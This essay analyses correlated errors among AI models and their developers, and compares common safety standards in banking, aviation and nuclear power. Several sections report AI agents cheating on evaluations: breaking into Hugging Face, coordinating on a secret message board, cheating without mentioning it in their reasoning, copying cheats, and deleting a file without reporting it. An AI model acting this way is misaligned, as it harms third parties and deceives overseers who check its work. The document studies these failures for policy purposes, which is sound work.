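When several parties tend to be wrong in the same way on the same occasion, they have correlated errors, and counting heads exaggerates how much their agreement is worth. A standard formula from statistics shows by how much. Suppose that n developers each make a forecast, that their errors have the same variance v, and that any two of the errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is:

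(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of v/m. The two are equal when:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This m is the effective number of independent opinions. If five developers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, they count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more developers hardly helps:

| Correlation between errors | Five developers count as | Ten developers count as | Any number counts as at most |
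|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation between frontier developers' errors of judgement, and it probably differs from one subject to another. The formula also assumes that all the developers are equally accurate and that every pair of them is equally alike, which isn't true.

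Views can differ widely without being independent. Suppose one company always expects AI to progress twice as fast as another does, but both base their forecasts on the same benchmark. A flaw in the benchmark would distort both forecasts, however far apart they are. To make the forecasts more independent, at least one company would have to use different evidence, not just interpret the same evidence differently.

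### Models that give the same wrong answers

Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same errors, but not how often their developers do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. They checked how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

On HELM, a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have produced 33% agreement. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually more answers per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

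These are rates of agreement, so they can't go straight into the formula. One way to interpret the 60% is to suppose that some questions lead both models to the same wrong answer and that the models guess at random on the rest. The misleading questions would then make up 40% of the total, since 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.6.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a human's. For two typical models from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. At that level, five models would count as 1.4 independent ones. But the estimate may be too high, because they measured every model's error against the same human rating. If the human misjudged an applicant, all the models would appear to err in the same direction.

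Buying models from different companies did little to prevent identical mistakes. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Accuracy had a larger effect. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. If this pattern holds, frontier models' mistakes will become more alike as the models improve.

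Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of being rejected by all of them. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, which is about the rate that five or six independent firms would produce.

The study is limited evidence about safety. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and choosing a wrong answer in an exam is very different from breaking into another company's computers. Badly written questions could also explain some of the agreement. The results are best read as a reason not to assume that models from different companies have different faults.

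### The Hugging Face incident and others like it

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking skills, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their secret message board.

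The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution, and some began searching other companies' systems for the answers. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. Most of the agents already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had found them, so their attacks did not raise their scores.

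OpenAI had the means to prevent the attack. It monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The evaluations also lacked the safeguards around its public products. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT setup made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. One team had noticed some of the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not realize what the messages meant.

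OpenAI believed in monitoring but failed to apply it everywhere, so its opinions about safety were not the problem. An inspection of developers' test environments might have revealed this failure, but a survey of their opinions would not have.

Other companies' models have also crossed the limits of their tests. Chan and Ortutay's count of such hacks included one by a model from Meta. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model that ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, after a setup mistake had made its task impossible. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of similar cases, includes 25 in which an agent both overstepped its limits and behaved deceptively. No agent in those 25 cases managed to disable the monitoring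 or erase the evidence, so routine checks could have caught them all.

AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and every one tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI and Anthropic have different histories and philosophies, but their models shared this fault. Both companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and a model trained this way can learn that a shortcut earns the same reward as real work.

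Developers could also share a blind spot in their defences. OpenAI's plans rely heavily on monitoring what models write as they reason. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. The reasoning was revealing in OpenAI's incident, so the method is worth using. But if every developer relied mainly on it, they could all miss a model that cheated without mentioning it.

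Contact between agents can make their failures more alike. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat.

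Vaid also arranged 256 agents in networks. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The same agents may make fairly independent errors when they work separately but nearly all make the same error once they can read one another's work, so r in the formula is not a fixed property of the models.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The strongest evidence that frontier models are not all alike came out in early December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

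Each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated, over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
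| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models could be due to chance. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so we can't be sure that it cheats more than GPT-6.2 Sol. But chance cannot explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

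Gray Swan's range is much wider than the one AISI found in July, partly because AISI tested only five models from two companies. AISI used hacking tasks, in which a model has to attack one system and leave others alone, while Gray Swan used a broader set of jobs. The newer OpenAI models' low scores on Gray Swan's test therefore don't prove that they would do better than their predecessors on AISI's.

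Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and the rate for Anthropic's Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions. A company's philosophy can't explain differences between its own models. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that the details of training account for much of the variation. That is encouraging, because developers can change their training.

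Executives' public positions are a poor guide to these scores. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all supported some form of slowdown in September, yet their companies' models include both the best and the worst in the table. A customer or regulator can't tell from Musk's opinion of Amodei's essay whether Grok cheats. Stated views on policy differ a great deal. The basic methods of training and monitoring probably differ less, since the leading companies all build large language models and train them with rewards, but small differences in how they apply those methods seem to produce large differences in safety.

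Both sides of the policy debate can use these results. Advocates of variety can argue that the comparison is informative only because the companies trained their models differently, and that the worst performers now have a better example to learn from. Advocates of common standards can reply that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were on sale anyway, and that a rival's 0.8% cheating rate does little to help where the danger depends on the least careful party. These arguments are compatible, because a rule that capped the rate of cheating without prescribing a training method would preserve the useful variety and remove the dangerous part.

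### When companies test each other's models

Until recently, most public information about a model's safety came from its own developer, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their findings that August.

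In the exercise, Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions on OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Neither approach is safer in every case, because a refusal can leave somebody without help. Anthropic found that nearly all the models from both companies were sycophantic to some degree, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear.

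However, the exercise was voluntary, and both companies involved wanted to look careful. A developer whose model cheats half the time would have less reason to give a rival access to it.

One good score is not enough to judge a developer. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A single ranking would have hidden this result, and a rule based on cheating alone could reward a developer for neglecting other dangers.

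Having both open and closed models available can help after a security incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran the model on its own hardware, so it could reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events without sending stolen passwords to another company. It could not have kept the evidence in-house if all capable models had been closed.

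However, different cheating rates do not show that models fail independently. Suppose a company gives the same job to Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen and compares the results, so that cheating goes unnoticed only when both models cheat. If their failures are independent, this will happen in 0.041 × 0.186, or 0.8%, of jobs. If Opus cheats only on jobs where Gemini also cheats, it will happen in 4.1% of jobs, and the comparison will catch none of Opus's cheating.

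The same problem arises when one model marks another's work. In the study by Kim and colleagues, models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model in each test environment, so researchers could check how often different models cheat in the same environments. A company should want to know this overlap before it relies on one developer's model to supervise another's.

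## What common standards did in banking, aviation and nuclear power

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a law could add to the problem by making every developer follow the same bad rule. Advocates of common standards think shared rules prevent disasters that careful companies can't prevent alone. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have worked under common standards for decades, and their history partly supports both views.

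### How the Basel rules set risk weights

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in, as opposed to the money it has borrowed. The bank invests both, and if the investments fall in value, the capital takes the first loss, like the down payment on a house.

In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from several countries, agreed on a minimum level of capital for international banks. They wanted to make banks safer and to stop countries from competing through weaker rules. The minimum was 8%, but the committee adjusted it for risk, so a bank needed less capital for assets that regulators considered safe. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, gives the amounts:

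| What the bank does with $1,000 | Risk weight | Capital it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lends it to a business | 100% | $80 |
| Lends it to a homebuyer | 50% | $40 |
| Buys highly rated mortgage securities | 20% | $16 |
| Buys US government bonds | 0% | $0 |

A mortgage security pays investors from a pool of home loans. The $16 figure came later than the others, when regulators began using credit ratings to set the weights. A bank with $40 of capital could then make one $1,000 mortgage or buy $2,500 of mortgage securities.

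The low weight for mortgages was partly political, since some governments wanted to encourage home ownership, but it was also reasonable in the 1980s. Homebuyers who got loans had good credit, and their houses were worth much more than they owed. By the mid-2000s, lenders were also making subprime mortgages to people with poor credit, many of whom could repay only if their house gained enough value for them to refinance. Rating agencies gave securities backed by these loans the same high ratings as before. A bank could therefore take more risk and earn a higher return without needing more capital.

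When house prices fell, investors could not tell which banks held the bad mortgages, so they stopped making short-term loans against mortgage securities. Banks had to sell the securities to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, and even banks that had sold nothing had to mark down what they owned. Many banks managed risk with similar statistical models, which led them to sell at the same time. The losses spread beyond America. In January 2007, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of dollar asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that often paid for mortgage securities, and banks from outside the United States sponsored $412 billion of it.

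### Whether the weights caused the herding

Romano, a professor at Yale Law School, thinks the Basel rules turned an American problem into a global one by giving banks everywhere a reason to buy the same assets. Her main evidence is that banks held more mortgage securities than insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, which did not have to follow the Basel rules. Friedman and Kraus, in *The Worst Regulation in History?*, say banks held three times as much, relative to their size. They blame the Recourse Rule of 2001, an American regulation that made capital requirements depend on credit ratings. According to the Mercatus Center, banks that packaged loans into securities began to hold more top-rated securities after this rule cut the capital required for them to 1.6%.

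However, most American banks held few of these securities. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2014), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, estimated that holdings exceeded core capital at some large banks but were trivial at the typical bank. In slides on the same research, Erel and colleagues put the median at 0.15% of assets in 2006. All these banks faced similar capital rules, so the rules cannot fully explain why some bought so much. Erel and colleagues think a better explanation is that banks that created such securities to sell kept a share of them.

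These findings are compatible with Romano's if a few very large banks did most of the buying and a few large failures were enough to cause a panic. The Recourse Rule is harder to reconcile with her argument, because it shows that countries free to choose their own rules may still choose similar ones. American regulators wrote it themselves, before the United States had adopted the second Basel agreement, and it treated mortgage securities much as that agreement did.

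Romano also admits that banks might have herded anyway. A manager who loses money alongside everyone else is less likely to be blamed, and a government that would let one bank fail will probably rescue the banks if they all fail together. In her view, the weights made herding easier by showing banks which assets to crowd into.

### Romano's case for different rules

Romano's remedy is to let countries depart from the Basel rules under supervision. She set out the procedure in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014):

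1. A country proposes a departure from the common rules.
2. Other countries review the proposal and decide whether to approve it.
3. If they approve it, they monitor its effect on systemic risk, the risk that trouble in the financial system will damage the whole economy.
4. If the departure turns out to increase that risk, they withdraw their approval.

A country might, for example, replace risk weights with a simple leverage ratio, which requires the same capital for every $1,000 of assets, whatever the assets are. It would also require banks to have some subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. Regulators could then compare results across countries. Romano also wants experiments within countries, and cites one from 2004, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed a restriction on short selling for some stocks but not others. Company managers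 had predicted harm, but the commission found none and changed the rule.

Romano proposes a common standard with exceptions, and each exception needs a reviewer, continuing inspection and somebody with the power to end it. Her proposal therefore gives little support to people who want AI developers left alone, but she gives a good reason to fear a standard without exceptions.

Romano's safeguard relies on reviewers noticing danger in time. In May 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said he did not expect significant spillovers from subprime mortgages to the rest of the economy. Reviewers with the same information would probably have approved some dangerous departures and rejected some useful ones. Romano could answer that a mistake would ruin fewer banks if countries had different rules. For AI, that answer works only if the harm stays in the country that made the mistake.

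Countries also pursue their own interests. When they negotiated what counts as capital, Japan, the United States, France and Germany each got the definition to include assets that their own banks held. A process for approving departures from the common standard would give countries more opportunities to do this, though the common standard did not prevent it either.

### The reply that banks had too little capital

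The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig put more emphasis on how little capital banks had. In the Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion*, an extract from their book, they write that some major institutions had capital equal to only 2% or 3% of their total assets when the crisis began. The Swiss bank UBS would have become insolvent without help from the Swiss government and a Singaporean state fund.

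Thin capital and uniform holdings can together cause many banks to fail at once. Suppose ten banks all own the same assets, which lose 5% of their value. If each bank's capital is 2.5% of its assets, all ten fail. If it is 10%, none does. Now suppose only five of the banks own those assets. With 2.5% capital, only those five fail, so variety halves the number of failures, whereas 10% capital would prevent them all. If the loss were 12%, even banks with 10% capital would fail if they owned those assets, and variety would again save half of the ten.

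In this example, a strict enough common rule would have prevented the disaster. Admati and Hellwig want such a rule, and in 2010 one of them helped write a report to the German government that recommended capital of at least 10% of total assets. BIS's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* says that banks had built up too much debt while their risk-weighted ratios still looked strong. The Basel Committee's revised rules include a leverage ratio, but they still allow capital of about 3% of total assets, and Admati and Hellwig doubt that they would have made much difference in 2007.

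The effects of the risk weights and of low capital are hard to separate, because the weights allowed banks to hold so little capital. A bank with $16 of capital behind $1,000 of mortgage securities loses all its capital if the securities fall by 1.6%, whereas a bank with $80 can survive a fall of almost 8%. Admati (2015) blames both, describing capital levels as dangerously low and the weights as a further source of systemic risk. Goodhart and Wagner (2012) complain in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* that even the revised rules ignore how similar the big banks have become.

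Romano concedes that a leverage ratio would not lead banks to imitate one another, because it does not reward them for holding one asset instead of another. So a common standard is more likely to spread a mistake if it favours a particular way of doing business. A law that gave AI developers lighter duties for using one approved monitoring method would work like a risk weight, which rewards banks for holding certain assets. Developers would adopt that method and all miss the same problems. A duty to report accidents would not have this effect.

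A required safety test falls in between. Companies required to meet a numerical target tend to find ways to meet it that defeat its purpose, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. If every developer trained its models to pass one test, a good score would gradually become weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### How aviation learns from crashes

Aviation provides much better evidence for common standards. Under the Chicago Convention, an international treaty, governments have to investigate accidents and report what they find, so an airline in Brazil can learn from a crash in Norway. Regulators certify each new design before airlines can use it, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. If a certified design proves unsafe, a regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type.

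Flying has become far safer under these arrangements. MIT News' *Study* reports how often passengers died, from research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

A passenger in the last period was about 39 times safer than one in the first. Barnett suggests several causes, including better technology, extensive training and the work of American regulators and accident investigators, but the study did not measure how much each contributed. Some of the improvement would surely have happened without common rules, because aircraft makers and airlines lose money when planes crash.

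Differences in airline safety between countries show that a common rule is not enough. In the two safest groups of countries, about one passenger died per 80 million boardings from 2018 to 2022. In the remaining countries the rate was 36.5 times that of the safest group, although nearly all countries belong to the same treaty. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that governments had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and only 19% in Africa. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents could fail in the same way if nobody checked that the reports arrived.

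IATA also inspects airlines itself. In 2025, airlines on its audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, while airlines not on it had 2.55. The audits probably help, but careful airlines may also be more willing to undergo them, and some unregistered airlines fly from airports with poor runways. So the comparison doesn't show how much safer the audits make an airline.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

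The worst recent failure of this system involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in March 2017 as a new version of a plane it had first certified in 1967. In October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. Less than five months later another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

Both planes had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover.

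The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air plane's previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the moving part of the tail, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next day's crew didn't know that using them had saved the plane.

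The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed the plane's two crashes on engineering mistakes, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee replied that the rules needed fixing if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months.

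The FAA relies on manufacturers to do much of its checking. At Boeing, a unit of the company's own employees performs certification work on the agency's behalf. In its guidance, the FAA denies that it has ever let companies certify themselves, and says that Congress told it to delegate more. The arrangement uses the engineers who know Boeing's planes best, but their employer wants the planes to pass. According to Good Morning America, the House committee's report found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, which helped the company avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) says the report also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing".

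The mandatory fix also failed to prevent a second crash. After the first, the FAA issued an emergency directive about what pilots should do if the nose kept dropping, but it let the MAX keep flying. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, European regulators followed a day later, and the FAA acted the day after that. This is a point in Romano's favour, because other regulators had largely accepted the FAA's approval of the design, and it helped that they could still act on their own judgement.

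The FAA then stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX. In September 2025 it began to let the company issue some of them again, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks. Inspectors found similar quality in both sets of weeks, and FAA (2026) announced in July that Boeing could resume the job in full. This was a sensible way to test whether delegation is safe, but it covered only whether Boeing builds each plane to the approved design, and the fault in the MAX was in the design itself.

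Under Amodei's proposal, embedded evaluators would work for an outside organization, which avoids one weakness of Boeing's arrangement. But they would still depend on the company to tell them which parts of a system were new and dangerous. Boeing's handling of MCAS suggests that a developer should not decide alone what counts as critical.

### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power companies did more than the law required. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) remained the legal regulator.

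INPO evaluates each plant about once every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Its teams include staff from other companies, who can recognize a badly run control room from experience. A CSIS presentation emphasizes the role of chief executives, who sit on INPO's board and hear the results directly. The industry helps write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. INPO also shares lessons between plants. In one case, a reactor specialist from Exelon spent a week helping a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor.

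Companies accepted these intrusions mainly because they feared one another's accidents. The NRC explained in an American report to an international safety convention that utilities recognized that any one company's actions would affect them all. They had reason to think so. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, notes that utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978 and that 97 cancellations cost the industry billions of dollars. Safety also saved money. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

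Companies joined INPO voluntarily, but they could not leave the NRC's jurisdiction, so a company that ignored its peers would still have faced government inspectors. When a presidential commission considered a similar institute for oil companies after the Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that the institute would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

Plants have improved much since 1979. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures from James Ellis, who led the institute at the time. A typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and later about 91%. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from around seven a year to none. Camacho describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

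It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused, because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also changed its methods after the accident. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO more than the NRC, thinks much of the rise in output during the 1980s came from growing demand for electricity, because the country had built more plants than it needed. But he credits INPO with bringing the worst plants closer to the best, which is what an industry needs when its least careful company sets the risk for everyone.

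The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence that INPO improved safety than it seems. Suppose that without INPO there would have been one such accident every 30 years on average. The chance of none in the 47 years since 1979 would still be e^(−47/30), or about 21%. The fall in shutdowns is better evidence because shutdowns used to be common enough for a change in their rate to be measured.

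INPO may now be losing influence over the industry. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others say it is too early to commit, which is reasonable for a company whose reactor is still only a design. But the NRC's chairman has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by arguing that the industry already has a strong safety culture. If newcomers stay out of INPO while the NRC inspects less, they could escape much of the scrutiny that made that culture strong.

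### How AI compares

| Question | Banking | Aviation | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are failures frequent enough to learn from? | Crises are rare | Yes | Shutdowns were, but meltdowns are not | Cheating and escapes are, but catastrophes are not |
| Did people know the right practice when they set the standard? | Only for the mortgages of the time | Mostly | Mostly, from the best plants | For security and reporting, but not for controlling much stronger models |
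| Can parties leave? | Yes, by moving business to unregulated lenders | Rarely | They can leave INPO but not the NRC | Possibly, by moving abroad or publishing weights |
| How fast can the standard change? | Over many years | In days for a repair, in years for a rule | Fairly fast at INPO, slower at the NRC | Nobody has settled this, and models change within months |

Minor failures are useful to AI developers if they have the same causes as major ones. Nuclear operators could learn from shutdowns because a plant with sloppy maintenance has more of them and is probably more likely to have a serious accident. AI models that cheat on tests or get out of them may likewise reveal faults that would matter more in a stronger model. But a good record can mislead if it depends on temporary conditions. From 1998 to 2006, rising house prices let subprime borrowers refinance on time, and regulators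 saw little reason to worry. A model that behaves well while its tasks are easy and people can check its work might also be safe only under those conditions.

Common standards are easier to set when the right practice is already known. The 737 MAX is the clearest example, because engineers knew that a critical system should not depend on one sensor and the solution was to enforce that. The Basel Committee had a harder job because it had to guess how risky each kind of asset would be in the future. Requiring AI companies to protect their weights from theft is closer to the 737 MAX case. Anyone writing a rule for how to align a model more capable than any human would be in a position closer to the Basel Committee's, and should expect to be wrong.

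Banks avoided the Basel rules partly by moving loans off their books. By June 2007, lending outside the regulated system had reached about $22 trillion, compared with $14 trillion of liabilities at traditional banks, although the first figure is gross and overstates the difference. Airlines have fewer ways to avoid common standards, because other countries can refuse to let them land. The European Union banned Lion Air from 2007 to 2016. Governments could similarly keep an unsafe AI service out of their markets, but a ban would do little about a model that people had already downloaded.

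Speed may be the hardest condition for AI to meet. Eurofi (2026) reported in March that almost all members of the Basel Committee had adopted the rules the committee wrote after the 2008 crisis, but the United States had still not published its draft, and Britain had delayed its own rules as a result. A global AI standard that took as long to revise would cover models that nobody used any more. Aviation regulators can order a repair within days because the law already gives them the power and they know which aircraft need the repair.

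### Where the analogies break down

Capital absorbs a bank's losses whatever their cause, so a bank can survive a mistake that neither it nor its regulator foresaw, and a government can supply more capital if the bank runs out. AI has no similar reserve, for example to protect people from an engineered virus. Admati and Hellwig's answer, a simple common rule with a wide margin of safety, is therefore harder to apply to AI than Romano's warning about shared mistakes.

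The comparison with aviation fails in two ways. Aviation became safe partly by learning from fatal crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people, and regulators could then ground or repair the remaining planes. An AI accident might be too large to learn from in this way, and nobody can recall a published model. Unlike aircraft inspectors, AI evaluators also have to worry that the system they are inspecting will deceive them. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company's systems to cheat on their tests.

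Nuclear companies had less to lose by helping one another than AI developers do. In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity as regional monopolies, so a safer plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Florida. AI developers compete for the same customers and employees, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. It is also unclear whether an accident at one AI company would hurt its rivals or send them customers. Hassabis's proposed standards body would resemble INPO in relying on industry money and expertise, but it would probably need more legal power than INPO has, because its members would have less reason to cooperate.

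## How rules can be made while opinions differ

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could tell a badly run plant what to fix because its inspectors had seen well-run ones. Nobody has yet seen an AI much more capable than people being controlled, and estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Lawmakers who want a rule before the experts agree need a way to make decisions when expert opinions conflict.

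### Three advisers and one rule

Suppose three advisers tell a senator that the chance of AI causing a catastrophe costing 100 units is 0.1%, 5% and 30%. A proposed rule would cost 1 unit and halve the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the rule saves an average of 50p units, so it is worth its cost only if p is above 2%. The first adviser objects to the rule because he or she expects it to save only 0.05 units. The other two expect it to save 2.5 and 15 units, which is more than it costs.

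The senator could average the three figures, which gives 11.7%, so the rule passes easily. This is the correct calculation if each adviser is equally likely to be right. But the third adviser's figure makes up 85% of the total, and that adviser could raise the mean to 21.7% by saying 60% instead of 30%.

Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 2.7%, barely enough to pass the rule. With this formula, the sceptic is the one who gains by exaggerating. Changing the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the result to 1.3% and defeat the rule, but would hardly affect the ordinary mean. The decision could therefore depend on which formula is used, and few senators would think to ask about that.

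A vote also passes the rule, by two to one. Exaggerating doesn't help an adviser, because one who says 60% has the same single vote as one who says 3%. But for the same reason, a vote doesn't reflect how much each side thinks is at stake. If the second adviser had said 1.5%, the rule would have failed by two to one, even though its two opponents expected net losses of only 0.95 and 0.25 units and its one supporter expected a net gain of 14.

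Votes can also be inconsistent when a decision has several parts. Suppose one adviser on a committee of three thinks the danger is serious and the rule would work. Another thinks the danger is serious but the rule would fail, and the third thinks the rule would work but the danger is trivial. A majority believes the danger is serious and a majority believes the rule would work, yet only one of the three supports the rule. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It gives a lot of power to whoever decides whether the committee votes on the reasons or on the rule.

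Taken literally, guarding against the worst case counts against the rule, because a catastrophe can happen either way and the total loss would be 101 units with the rule and 100 without. A more sensible version is to act on the most pessimistic adviser's forecast. This would mean adopting the rule even at a cost of 14 units, nearly all of which the first adviser would consider wasted. A new adviser who forecast 90% could justify a cost of up to 45 units. The most worried adviser would then decide for everyone, which is like the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

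### Doing tolerably under every view

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, set out another approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It is now known as robust decision making, and it suits cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts take these steps:

1. They test each policy against many possible futures.
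2. They look for the futures in which the most promising policy does badly.
3. They change the policy so that it does better in those futures, and test it again.
4. They show the decision-makers which trade-offs remain.

A robust policy does tolerably in nearly all the futures, even if it isn't the best policy for any of them.

The senator could treat each adviser's forecast as one possible future and look for a second policy. Suppose a duty to report accidents would cost 0.01 units and cut the risk by a fifth. It would save 20p units, so it is worth adopting whenever p is above 0.05%, as it is in all three forecasts. The table gives each option's total expected cost, including the cost of the policy itself, assuming that the duty removes a fifth of whatever risk the rule leaves.

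| Option | If the chance is 0.1% | If it is 5% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Reporting duty | 0.09 | 4.01 | 24.01 |
| Rule | 1.05 | 3.50 | 16.00 |
| Both | 1.05 | 3.01 | 13.01 |

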